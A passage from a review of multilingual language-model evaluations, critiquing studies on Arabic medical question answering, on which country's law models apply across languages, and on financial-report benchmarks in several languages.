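*D*(English ‖ Arabic) = Σ *p*English(*t*) × log[*p*English(*t*) / *p*Arabic(*t*)].

The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. If the English run gives B a probability of 0.7 and the other three letters 0.1 each, while the Arabic run gives A 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the divergence is about 1.17.

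### What the Arabic run contains

On questions that Mistral-Small-3.2-24B answered correctly only in English, the tuned lens showed that the correct answer's probability rose to the English level through the middle layers of the Arabic run, then fell before the output. Patching had almost no effect in the early layers, but recovered more than 80% of the gap at layer 24 and 171% at its peak. The divergence rose sharply at layer 34. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* concludes that the model has the medical knowledge in Arabic but fails to route it to the output.

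Patching can't establish that, because an Arabic run that had understood nothing could still benefit from receiving the English run's hidden state. Patching shows that this state contains enough to produce the right answer. If it only cleared a blockage in the Arabic run, it should bring that run up to the English level, not far beyond. On the scale above, 171% would mean that the patched run gave B a probability of 0.88, compared with 0.60 in the English run. The English state may simply contain the letter B by that point.

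Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, tested for this with reading-comprehension questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 148 of them correctly in English but not in Italian. When the team patched in the matching English state at layer 14, just before the last token, 68.9% of the Italian answers became correct. They then patched in the state from an unrelated English question with the same answer letter. Only 41.2% of the 148 answers depended on having the matching question, so about two fifths of the apparent repairs needed only the letter. Patching at the last token of the last layer appears to repair nearly every answer, because the model then just prints the English answer.

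Qian and Scherrer's reading-comprehension results also fit the idea that the patch imports an answer. Patching in a state from another run at layer 17 made Gemma-3-4B repeat that run's prediction in 80% of cases, compared with 30% at layer 16. Their control used states from other questions but didn't match the answer letter, so it can't distinguish the effect of the letter from the effect of the answer's meaning.

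The Arabic study describes no control patches of either kind. Another useful check would be to order the options differently in the two languages. If Burkitt lymphoma is B in English but D in Arabic, a patched run that outputs B has copied the letter, while one that outputs D has received information about the disease, though still from the English run.

Only the tuned lens gives direct evidence about what the Arabic run contains. One mundane explanation for the rise and fall in the correct answer's probability is that the model first narrows its output to the answer letters, spreading probability over all of them, and then shifts towards a wrong one. The same pattern should appear on questions the model gets wrong in both languages, but the correct answer's probability stayed flat on those, which supports the study's conclusion.

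Guessing is harder to rule out, and it may account for many of the questions this model got right only in English. If the middle layers favour A whatever the question, lucky English guesses will include many questions whose answer is A, and the middle layers of the Arabic run will seem to contain those answers too. A stronger test would take the answer from the middle layers of the Arabic run on every question, including those the model already gets right. If overall accuracy rose above the usual Arabic score, those layers would really contain the knowledge.

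The sharp rise in divergence is weaker evidence than it appears. The study calculated divergence with the ordinary logit lens, so low values in the early layers may mean only that both predictions were meaningless. Layer 34 is the first where the divergence exceeded its average across layers by one standard deviation, a reasonable but arbitrary threshold. However, the test asks for a Latin letter in both languages, so the late failure isn't a failure to find the Arabic word.

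### Training only the layers before the split

The study used its diagnosis to decide which layers to train. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices alongside them. The targeted version, TLoRA, adds these only to layers 1 to 34. Its training minimises

loss = error on the Arabic answers + β × *D*(English ‖ Arabic) at layer 34.

The second term moves the Arabic predictions closer to the English ones, and β gives both terms equal weight at the start. The training set had 17,860 MedAraBench questions, with English machine translations for the second term. The untreated model scored 52.6% on MedAraBench in the main comparison and 50.8% in the layer-by-layer analysis because the two used different prompts.

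| Accuracy (%) | MedAraBench | MedArabiQ | AraSTEM | ArabicMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, untreated | 52.6 | 51.5 | 62.6 | 55.2 |
| With five worked examples | 53.7 | 46.3 | 61.5 | 57.6 |
| With questions translated into English | 57.8 | 54.0 | 71.5 | 56.8 |
| With AutoCAP (prompted to reason in several languages) | 59.7 | 54.0 | 68.4 | 59.6 |
| LoRA on all 40 layers, with the divergence term | 61.9 | 55.0 | 60.7 | 60.3 |
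| TLoRA | 62.1 | 60.0 | 65.1 | 61.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, untreated | 74.3 | 82.1 | 89.4 | 74.1 |

TLoRA scored 4.3 points higher than English translation on MedAraBench, but it had been trained on thousands of questions from the same collection. On the medical questions from AraSTEM, which TLoRA had not been trained on, translation scored 6.4 points higher. TLoRA averaged 62.2% across the four tests, and translation averaged 60.0%. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, scored far higher than both without any intervention.

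It is doubtful that the diagnosis caused the gain. Training layers 1 to 34 without the divergence term gave 62.5% on MedAraBench, slightly more than with it. The choice of layers also made little difference. With training steps of the same size, TLoRA and all-layer LoRA scored within a point of each other on the three larger tests. TLoRA's only clear lead was 5 points on MedArabiQ, which has just 100 questions. Ordinary all-layer LoRA without the divergence term scored much lower, at 42.6% on MedAraBench, but its training steps were nearly 14 times as large as those of the version with the term.

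Training only the late layers failed. Training layers 24 to 40 gave 53.5% on MedAraBench, and training layers 34 to 40 gave 47.3%, less than the untreated model. This is consistent with the fault beginning before the final layers, but equally consistent with the model having trouble reading Arabic medical questions, since it also interprets them in the early and middle layers.

TLoRA did not improve short written answers, as it should have if training had restored access to medical knowledge. On 940 questions that required a short answer in Arabic, it scored 29.7%, against 30.1% for the original model. Training layers 24 to 40, which had barely helped with multiple choice, raised the score to 38.1%. The late layers may matter more when the model has to produce Arabic words, as the work on facts and translation suggests. In 100 doctor–patient dialogues, TLoRA reached an acceptable conclusion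 about 65% of the time, up from 44%, though its replies were short and often mixed languages. All-layer LoRA did as well or slightly better.

### Other models, languages and professions

*Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* repeats the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Patching began to work at layer 18, and the divergence rose at layer 28. By the rule used for Mistral, layers 1 to 28 should have been the best to train, but layers 1 to 18 were chosen on the basis of their multiple-choice scores. Training layers 1 to 18, layers 1 to 28 or all 32 gave the same average accuracy on the four tests to within a tenth of a point, about 42.6%. Training on Arabic medical questions improved the Llama model, but restricting that training to particular layers did not improve it further.

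The other studies support the more general claim that hidden states from a successful run in one language can often correct a failing run in another. They cover several languages, but they test only translation, reading comprehension and simple facts, and most of their patching used models with at most 9 billion parameters. Reading comprehension also depends more on skill in the language than on stored knowledge.

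For law and finance, a convincing replication would need questions that name the country and written answers. For example, to test a German dismissal deadline, an evaluator could check whether "three weeks" appears in the middle layers when the question is in Turkish, then patch in states from English questions about Germany and about the United States. If the question named no country, a state patched in from English might carry American law and replace a correct local answer with a foreign one.

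## Testing whether the model applies the right country's law

An employee who asks in German how long they have to challenge a dismissal could be working in any of several countries. The deadline is three weeks in Germany and generally two in Austria. In Switzerland, someone who considers a dismissal abusive must object in writing before the notice period ends, then sue within 180 days of the end of the job. If a model answers "three weeks" to a worker in Vienna, the worker could miss the deadline and lose the case, even if the model parsed the German correctly.

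Exam-based tests tell the model which law to apply, so they don't measure whether it applies the right country's law when a user doesn't name a country. The instructions for *GPBam* (2026), a German public-law exam, tell the model to assume German law unless the question specifies otherwise. *LEXam*, by Fan and colleagues, is also largely in German and does the same for Swiss law.

### Varying the language and the law separately

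The Turkish-speaking warehouse worker in Germany needs German law explained in Turkish. To find out how well a model does this, an evaluator can put questions about both countries' laws in both languages, naming the country each time. The scores below are invented to show how the design works:

| Correct answers | German law | Turkish law |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in German | 90% | 50% |
| Asked in Turkish | 70% | 80% |

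Testing German law only in German and Turkish law only in Turkish would give scores of 90% and 80%. The model would seem to be 10 points worse in Turkish, and the evaluator would miss the score that matters to the worker, the 70% on German law in Turkish. With all four scores, the evaluator can see that asking in Turkish instead of German lowers the score on German law by 20 points but raises the score on Turkish law by 30, so this model recalls each country's law best in that country's language. If it had scored 90% in German and 70% in Turkish on German law, and 80% in German and 60% in Turkish on Turkish law, Turkish would be its weaker language for both.

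Existing tests fill parts of this grid. *One Law, Many Languages* (Stern and colleagues, 2023) keeps the legal system constant and varies the language, using tasks from Swiss law in five languages. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) uses English questions about the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, so only the law varies. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) uses court decisions from five countries, each in its own language, so the language and the law change together. None of the three uses the same questions about two countries' laws in both countries' languages. Filling the whole grid takes a lot of work because a translator has to express Turkish legal terms in German and German ones in Turkish, and some have no equivalent.

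### What models assume when nobody names a country

Questions that don't name a country need a separate test. Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts on public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies. A bilingual researcher produced English and Chinese versions. Seven models answered both versions under three conditions, which were no system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), a system prompt to be helpful and concise, and a system prompt to give only one answer. This produced 60 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 2,520 answers.

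One annotator labelled every answer by hand, without seeing which model had written it. An answer counted as American or Chinese if it named that country or relied on its institutions, such as the US tax agency. Other labels covered a different single country, several countries, general principles, and refusals or off-topic replies. A second person relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the first on 83.3% of them.

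Wang and Suresh measure the effect of the input language with two gaps:

China gap = share using China's rules when asked in Chinese − share using them when asked in English

US gap = share using US rules when asked in English − share using them when asked in Chinese

A gap of zero would mean that the language made no difference to how often the model assumed that country. Pooling the seven models gives these results:

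| System prompt | US rules, asked in English | US gap | China's rules, asked in Chinese | China gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 23.6% | 22.6 points | 51.0% | 47.4 points |
| Helpful and concise | 25.2% | 23.8 points | 45.2% | 44.5 points |
| Only one answer | 74.5% | 72.1 points | 53.3% | 52.6 points |

Requiring a single answer changed the English results far more than the Chinese ones. Most English answers compared several countries or stayed general until the prompt required a single answer, when three quarters used American rules and another 16% used those of a country other than the US or China. Answers to Chinese questions used Chinese rules about half the time under every system prompt, and most of the rest named no single country. An app developer who tells a model to be brief and decisive could therefore turn a cautious English answer into one based on American rules without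 mentioning the United States.

Both gaps were positive in all seven models, including the three from Chinese companies, but their size varied so much that an average is a poor guide to any particular model. Wang and Suresh report how the average for the four American models changes when they leave one out, which makes it possible to calculate individual gaps. With no system prompt, the China gap was about 7 points in one American model and 70 in another. When models had to give one answer, the smallest gap was 1.7 points, or a single prompt out of 60.

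The audit can't show what causes the gaps. American websites may dominate the English training text on taxes and employment, or the people who rated answers during post-training may have preferred American ones. Companies that offer models over the internet may also add hidden instructions for each region. Wang and Suresh mention all three possibilities but don't claim to separate their effects.

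The prompts also contain hints about the user's country. All the Chinese versions use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. The one on administrative appeals uses *xingzheng fuyi*, the name of a procedure in mainland Chinese law. The English versions use American spellings such as "labor". Inferring the user's country from these hints is reasonable but risky. Rewriting the prompts in traditional characters and British spelling would show how much the choice of default law depends on the language itself.

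The labels also don't distinguish an answer that opens with "In the United States" from one that describes American rules without saying so. A reader in Canada can at least tell that the first may not apply to them. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) illustrates the second kind with a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. It is wrong to tell the tenant that they generally have 30 days to file a claim, because there is no such universal deadline. The paper's preferred answer explains that deadlines depend on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and the forum. A flat refusal to discuss housing law also fails one of the paper's criteria. A test whose questions don't name a country should therefore give credit for asking where the user lives or for stating which country the answer assumes.

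*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) applied a rule of this kind to 3,077 questions that real users had asked chatbots. An answer failed if the question gave no sign of a country and the answer treated American laws, agencies or dollar limits as universal. It passed if it clearly said that the information was American or told the user to check local rules. In one failure, a user asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, and the model listed US federal agencies and the US government's job site.

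| Answers with an unflagged American default | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.9% | 20.8% |

These figures combine the team's separate results for factual and analytical questions. They are far lower than the 74.5% in Wang and Suresh's audit, but the two tests measure different things. WildSEEK covers topics from nutrition to religion, and many of its questions have the same answer everywhere. Only 247 of its questions are about law. The models tested on it were also free to compare countries or add a warning.

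Web search made the problem worse in two of the three models. All the questions were in English, so the search results may have been mostly American, but the study didn't test this.

The percentages are rough because GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, graded the answers. It was wrong on about one in six of the 31 answers that people had also labelled for this criterion. The human annotators didn't agree well with each other either. Their kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.28 at first and only 0.40 after they discussed their differences. One reason may be that the criterion is broad. The examples of failure include an answer about making money that recommended Craigslist and DoorDash, which reflects an American outlook but isn't really a mistake about the law.

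### The same facts under Chinese, Californian and German law

When a question names the country, the model doesn't have to guess which country's law applies, but it can still apply another country's rule. Yang, Tan and colleagues tested this with 6,149 questions in *CROSSLEX* (published August 2026). They began with 55 legal issues that arise in China, California and Germany, in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. For each issue they wrote seven sets of facts that mention no country, then worked out the result under each legal system.

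One set of facts concerns a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract's validity may depend on whether the guardian ratifies it. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, it may need the legal representative's consent beforehand or approval afterwards. CrossLex turns facts like these into three tasks:

- The single-country task names one country and asks for the result there. For Germany, the model should choose the option about the legal representative's consent.
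- The combined task offers several complete sets of results for China, California and Germany. The model has to choose the set in which all three are correct.
- The matching task provides a pool of possible results, and the model assigns one to each country. It gets the item right only if all three assignments are correct.

The model also has to cite the law behind its answer. Suppose the answer key lists sections 107 and 108 of the German Civil Code, and the model cites 107 and 110. Half of its citations are correct (precision) and it has found half of the required ones (recall). The citation score, called F1, combines the two:

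F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The citation score here is 0.5. CrossLex's main measure, Grounded Joint, gives an item its citation score if the answer is right and zero if it is wrong, then averages over all items. A model that answered every item correctly but had a citation score of 0.5 on each would score 50%.

The results below cover models released by July 2026, so they exclude the strongest models of December. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores and describe only the matching items that a model got wrong.

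| Results (%) | Single country | Combined | Matching, all three right | Countries right on failed items | Citation score on failed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 56 | 48 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 57 | 48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 | 54 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 8 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 48 | 25 |

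The CrossLex team concludes that models know each country's law but often confuse one country's law with another's. The published scores for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, suggest a more mundane explanation for those two models.

GPT-5.6 assigned the right result to China in 47.6% of the matching items, to California in 46.6% and to Germany in 50.7%. These are barely higher than the 43.7% of items in which it got all three right. A model that confuses two countries should still get the third one right, which would push the separate scores well above the joint one. This happened with Llama, whose score was 77.8% for California but 27.6% for all three countries together. The share of countries a model got right on the items it failed is

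(sum of the three country scores − 3 × joint score) / (3 × (100 − joint score)).

For GPT-5.6 this is 13.8 / 168.9, or about 8%. Matching three results to three countries at random would give about 20% on failed items, or somewhat less if the pool contained extra wrong results. GPT-5.6 did worse than random matching would on questions about laws it evidently knew.

GPT-5.6's citations were also much worse on the matching items it got wrong. If CrossLex averages both of its citation measures over items in the same way, GPT-5.6's citation score was about 5% on those items and 37% on the ones it got right. Claude's scores were 48% and 52%. A model that mixed up Chinese and German law would still cite some of the right statutes. A score near zero for both countries and citations suggests instead that the answer was cut off, missing or in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

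The way the team selected questions supports the same conclusion. The team kept a question only if three models, working without the answer key, agreed on the answer and gave citations that matched the legal sources. Lawyers then reviewed the remaining questions. Two of the three models were GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their successors are very unlikely to have lost the knowledge needed to answer more than half of these questions. The team should count GPT-5.6's unreadable answers separately before anyone quotes 43.7% as the rate at which it keeps legal systems apart.

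Claude, Qwen and GLM show a more believable pattern. When they failed a matching item, they still got more than half of the countries right and cited the law about as well as usual. Claude's single-country scores were 98.7% for China and California and 97.4% for Germany. If its errors were independent, it should have matched all three correctly about 95% of the time, but the actual figure was 86.9%. This 8-point gap is the best evidence in CrossLex that a strong model can get each rule right on its own and still assign it to the wrong country. However, the matching items may be harder, because the team favoured facts on which the countries' laws diverge. The distinctions can be subtle, as in the membership example, where both the Chinese and the German result depend on an adult's approval.

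The selection process probably also inflated the single-country and combined scores. When the three checkers disagreed, the team dropped the question or sent it back for rewriting. This removed badly written questions but also difficult ones, particularly those on which models tend to make different mistakes. The scores of 98% to 100% therefore come from questions on which three strong models already agreed, and a German employment lawyer would have little reason to trust those scores for contested points.

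A model can also score well on the combined task without being able to give all three results correctly. This is easiest to see in a small model such as GLM-4-9B, which scored 85.9% on the combined task but answered only 62.3% of the single-country questions about Germany correctly. On comparable questions, it could give all three results correctly at most 62.3% of the time. It could presumably rule out an option by identifying one wrong result for China or California, without being able to give the German one. The combined task is therefore a poor test of whether a model can separate legal systems.

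Citations were poor even where the answers were nearly perfect. On single-country questions, GPT-5.6 scored 60.0% on citations and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.1%. Strict scoring may explain part of the shortfall, since a model loses marks for leaving out a second relevant section. But a lawyer checking the answer needs the right section, so the citation score is more useful for that purpose than the 99.6%.

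To supply the model with statutes, the team built a retrieval system that identified the country in the question, searched that country's laws by keyword and gave the model what it found. Answers improved in some settings, but the gains in Grounded Joint were limited. The team take this to mean that models must also link the retrieved laws to the right results. The search method could also be at fault, because keyword search works badly when the question and the statute are in different languages, even with the lists of related terms that the team added. A better retrieval system might therefore help more.

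CrossLex doesn't report scores by language, so it can't show whether a model confuses German and Chinese law more often when someone asks in Chinese. It covers the grid's law dimension in much more detail than its language dimension.

### Three cities, one language

Applying the right country's law can also be a problem when everyone involved speaks English. Curran and colleagues took 100 problems from an American legal-advice forum, covering housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They removed local references, then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to solve each problem for Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The models date from late 2024, so the results are out of date, but the method is still useful.

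The team started from the practical problem and asked what each country's law does about it, an approach comparative lawyers call functionalism. Comparing countries statute by statute would be unfair, because one may put all its family law in a single code and another may spread it over several acts. CrossLex also aligns its legal issues by practical problem.

Each model had to answer, cite a specific provision and summarise it. Two lawyers on the team then looked up the provision and compared it with the summary. In a minor error, a model correctly stated California's 21-day limit for returning a tenant's deposit but cited the wrong subsection. In a major one, a model said a New South Wales provision covered defendants who fail to appear in court, but the provision concerned parole.

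| Place | Any error | Major error | Any error, leaving out "no law applies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 50% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 61% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 68% |

Models could answer that no written law applied, as Gemini did about a quarter of the time. The published error rates count these answers as free of error. The last column shows the rates recalculated without them, which raises all three rates but keeps the cities in the same order.

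All the questions were in English and named the city, so neither translation nor a hidden default explains the differences. Curran and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on more text about the law of larger places. California has about 39 million people and New South Wales about 8 million. On the Sydney questions, the models made errors in 39% of the answers that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies throughout Australia, and in all 32 answers that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales.

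The tenancy errors may also come from mixing up Australian states, several of which have a Residential Tenancies Act with its own section numbers. A model could get the subject and title right but take the section number from another state's act. Checking the wrong answers against the other states' acts would show whether this happened. The choice of problems may also have favoured Los Angeles, since Americans posted them and American law is more likely to have a ready-made rule for each.

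The team asked every question ten times and assessed the most frequent answer. The more often a model repeated an answer word for word, the less likely that answer was to contain an error, with a rank correlation of −0.89. Low repetition is therefore an easily measured warning sign that the model has only partly learned a provision. But measuring repetition won't reveal that a model defaults to one country's law, because a model that applies American law every time will repeat its answer very consistently.

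### When the language and the law change together

National court databases seem to offer an easy way to extend such tests to more countries, because they contain millions of decisions the courts have already labelled. Ovcharov used databases from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. The tasks include naming the type of court, the form of the decision and the subject of the case.

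Many of these answers appeared in the text itself. French decisions open with the name of the court, and Polish judgments carry the word for "judgment" as a heading. A keyword search with no language model identified the form of Dutch decisions correctly 96% of the time, compared with 50% for always choosing the more common form. Ovcharov then masked the names of the possible answers and ran the models again. Qwen3 32B and Claude Sonnet 5 had looked equally good on the Dutch task before masking, but Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, while Claude Sonnet 5 kept almost the same score.

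The scoring program had also distorted an earlier version of the results. It compared answers with a list that had no accents, so it marked *usnesení*, the correct Czech word for one kind of ruling, as wrong. Correcting this changed the range of scores on that task from 0.3–74.8% to 69.8–93.1%. Ovcharov withdrew several findings, including a claim that models could not understand the Czech categories without examples.

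One experiment offers evidence on whether language or law matters more. Ovcharov gave seven models worked examples from Ukraine instead of from the country being tested. Polish is closer to Ukrainian than French is, so if similar languages helped, the Ukrainian examples should have worked better for Polish. When the task was to name the type of court, they lowered scores by 13.8 points in Polish and only 2.0 in French. French court categories match the Ukrainian ones fairly well and Polish categories do not, so similar court systems may matter more than similar languages. But the experiment covered five countries and two tasks, too few to separate the effects of language and law.

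Ovcharov proposes two better comparisons, but neither has results yet. The first would test the law of Germany, Austria and Switzerland in German, and the second would test Swiss law in German, French and Italian. Federal statutes would suit the Swiss comparison because all three language versions are official, so an evaluator could write questions from the same article in each language without relying on a translation of the law. Court decisions are less suitable, because a court normally writes each one in a single language and the German cases differ from the French ones.

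The German-language comparison could start with the dismissal deadline. The evaluator would ask about it in German four times, once each for Germany, Austria and Switzerland and once without naming a country, then repeat all four questions in Turkish. An answer of "two weeks" for Germany would suggest that the model was applying Austrian law. "180 days" would be harder to trace because it is part of the Swiss rule and also the basic American limit for a discrimination complaint, so the evaluator should also ask the model to cite the statute.

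## Testing on company reports from different countries

Unlike exam questions, which test what a model has learned, a financial analyst's questions usually come with a document. For example, an analyst might supply a Greek company's annual report and ask for its operating profit. The figure is in the report, so the model doesn't need to have memorised it. But the model must have learned what operating profit is, recognise the Greek term for it and find the right numbers in an unfamiliar table. It should also identify which accounting rules the company followed, because those rules determine what the figure includes.

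American listed companies file an annual report called the 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission, following the American accounting rules, US GAAP. Most other countries use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), although some, such as Vietnam, have their own standard, as *FinStat2SQL* (2025) notes. Many companies also label their figures in a machine-readable format called XBRL, so that software can tell revenue from profit. The labels come from an official list of concepts, called a taxonomy. The American taxonomy has more than 17,000, according to *FinTagging* (2025).

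### Recognising a concept and finding all its figures

A shared taxonomy lets evaluators compare reports in different languages without translating them. In *Recognition Is Not Grounding*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test called MultiFinGround from the 2025 annual reports of 90 companies, 30 each in English, French and Greek. All the reports follow IFRS, and the companies had labelled their own figures. The team hid these labels from the models and used them as the answer key. Two accountants checked a tenth of the items.

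Suppose an English report gives revenue of 420 million euros, a French one gives 280 million and 250 million for the year before, and a Greek one gives 130 million. Each also states a profit. MultiFinGround sets four tasks on material like this:

- In fact identification, the model picks out the financial amounts from all the numbers on the page and classifies them, for example as a balance on one date or a flow over a year.
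- In concept recognition, the four revenue figures are already marked, and the model chooses "Revenue" from four labels.
- In exhaustive selection, the model gets the label "Revenue" and has to list all four figures. If it leaves out the 250 million, an analyst can't calculate the French company's growth.
- In concept discrimination, three excerpts mark one concept and a fourth marks a related one. The model has to find the odd one out without any labels to choose from.

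The recognition and selection tests use the same 521 groups of excerpts, with one excerpt per language in each group. The table covers the eight stronger models and a small, older one. All columns except the first and last include only the groups whose concept the model recognised.

| Results (%) | Concept recognised | At least one figure missed | Figures found, English | French | Greek | Unusable answers in selection |
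|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 99.0 | 26.6 | 79.6 | 80.9 | 77.7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.3 | 29.0 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 80.3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 98.5 | 31.8 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 61.4 | 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.8 | 34.0 | 74.9 | 76.9 | 68.9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.4 | 34.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 | 75.1 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.5 | 36.8 | 77.7 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.3 | 38.5 | 74.2 | 76.7 | 73.4 | 0 |
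| Qwen3.8-27B | 98.5 | 41.9 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 51.6 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.3 | 88.7 | 62.0 | 45.7 | 30.7 | 0 |

The eight stronger models recognised nearly every concept but missed at least one figure in roughly a quarter to two fifths of those groups. Part of this contrast arises because selection is the harder task. It requires finding about 8 figures among 41, whereas recognition offers four options, and a simple program that matched words in the English excerpt to the labels got 70.2% right. Still, the models seem to recognise the concepts, since they scored 89.4% to 97.5% even with twenty options.

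Qwen3.8-27B's result, the worst of the eight, is misleading. The model gave no usable answer in about 34% of the groups, because it often reached its output limit before finishing. If it failed equally often on the groups it had recognised, it missed a figure in only about 12% of those it answered, although these were probably the easier ones.

The other models tend to miss several figures in the same group. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, missed about 18% of the figures. Groups had 7.8 correct figures on average, so random misses would have affected nearly 80% of them, but only 29% had any.

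The answer key may be partly responsible. It includes every column in a row, even breakdowns by business segment or by type of shareholders' equity, while the published short version of the prompt gives only the current and prior year as an example. An answer that gave the company's total for both years but left out the breakdown would be marked incomplete, even though many analysts would want only the totals. Sorting the missed figures by type of column would show how often this happened.

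The differences between languages are small for most of the stronger models. All eight found the largest share of figures in French, and seven found the smallest share in Greek. The models are unlikely to read French better than English, so the French excerpts were probably easier. The French companies belong to France's main share index, while the Greek ones are generally smaller. Most of the English reports come from Dutch and Finnish companies. Qian and colleagues warn that language, company, sector and style vary together. Greek gaps of one or two points could easily come from differences between the documents, but the gaps of 6 to 7 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemma 4 are harder to explain that way. The small Qwen2.5-7B found only half as large a share of the figures in Greek as in English.

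Concept discrimination separated the models much more clearly. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash recognised 98.3% of concepts from a list but found the odd one out in only 35.6% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the odd one out in 95.1%. A model can therefore score highly with labelled options and still have a weak grasp of how related concepts differ.

None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and the four commercial ones ran with reasoning switched off. Reasoning greatly reduced the loss between languages in the Swedish medical tests by Molavi and colleagues, so the commercial models might do better with it switched on.

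### Knowing the local vocabulary

Company reports can contain unexplained terms. In *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025) asked models to expand financial acronyms in English and French. They tested five models from 2024 and 2025, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, before and after further training on finance.

| Correct expansions | English, before | French, before | English, after | French, after |
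|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 17% | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 39% | 17% | 49% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42% | 23% | 52% | 33% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 42% | 26% | 51% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 29% | 52% | 37% |

Caillaut and colleagues emphasise the improvement in French, which is larger as a percentage of the starting score. In points, the two languages gained similar amounts, so the gap between them hardly changed. It was 16 to 22 points before training and 15 to 21 after.

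The gap was much smaller on finance questions that the team took from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and translated into French. The three larger models scored 3 to 5 points lower in French before the extra training and 4 to 6 points lower after it. Financial ideas may carry over better than abbreviations, which a model has to learn separately in each language unless someone supplies a word list. But the acronym gap could also be larger because that test requires a written answer, or because its French acronyms are rarer than the English ones.

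### What else changes with the language

Company reports from different countries can differ in file format as well as language, so a lower score on one country's reports is not necessarily a language problem. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *FinReporting*, used GPT-4o in a system that extracted the same 18 items from American, Japanese and Chinese annual reports. Accuracy was 90.2% on the American reports, 88.4% on the Japanese and 82.1% on the Chinese. The American and Japanese filings carried XBRL labels, while the Chinese ones were PDFs whose tables the system had to reconstruct. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in accuracy to this difference in format.

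*EDINET-Bench* (Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) uses reports originally written in Japanese. It tests whether models can detect accounting fraud, predict whether profit will rise the next year and identify the company's industry. Fraud detection is scored by the chance that a model rates a random fraudulent report as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.73. A random forest, a conventional statistical method trained on similar reports, scored 0.75. On profit forecasts, GPT-5 scored 0.65 on the same scale and the best conventional method scored 0.56. The language models date from 2024 to August 2025.

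There is no matching English test, so these scores can't show whether Japanese made the tasks harder. The random forest reached 0.75 using only the numbers, which suggests that detecting fraud from an annual report is hard in any language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 0.63 to 0.73 when it received the report's text as well as its tables, so it evidently got useful information from the Japanese text.

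Sugiura and colleagues suggest building a similar test from American filings. Comparing results from the two tests would still mix the effect of language with differences in companies, auditors and accounting rules. The rules vary even within Japan, where companies can prepare group accounts under Japanese, American or international standards. *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese certification exams, includes a question on this choice.

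Each question in the PolyFiQA tests of *MultiFinBen* (Peng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) is in English and comes with financial statements from an American annual or quarterly report and news in English, Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and Greek. GPT-4o scored highest of 22 models, with 50.67% on the full benchmark, which also covers images and audio.

Peng and colleagues report scores of 7.50% on multilingual questions and 17.79% on questions in one language, and conclude that models struggle to work across languages. But the ten-point difference doesn't measure how well models carry knowledge between languages, because the two sets contain different questions and are scored differently. The single-language tests measure accuracy, while PolyFiQA, the multilingual test, measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

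In a 2026 competition at CLEF, a European evaluation conference, the best of 12 systems scored 31.18% on 256 unpublished PolyFiQA questions (Xie, Peng and colleagues, *Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 2*, 2026). The measure, ROUGE-1, is an F1 score like CrossLex's citation score, but it counts matching words instead of matching citations, so 31.18% isn't the share of answers that were right. If the reference is "Revenue fell 4% to $2.1 billion", the false answer "Revenue rose 4% to $2.1 billion" scores 83%, while the correct but less complete "Sales dropped by 4%" scores 20%.

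Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't measure factual correctness, and recommend that future editions report results separately for each language of evidence. Every question comes with news in all five languages, so the published scores can't show whether Greek articles were harder to use than Spanish ones. Removing one language at a time would help show this, but the test would still cover only American accounts.

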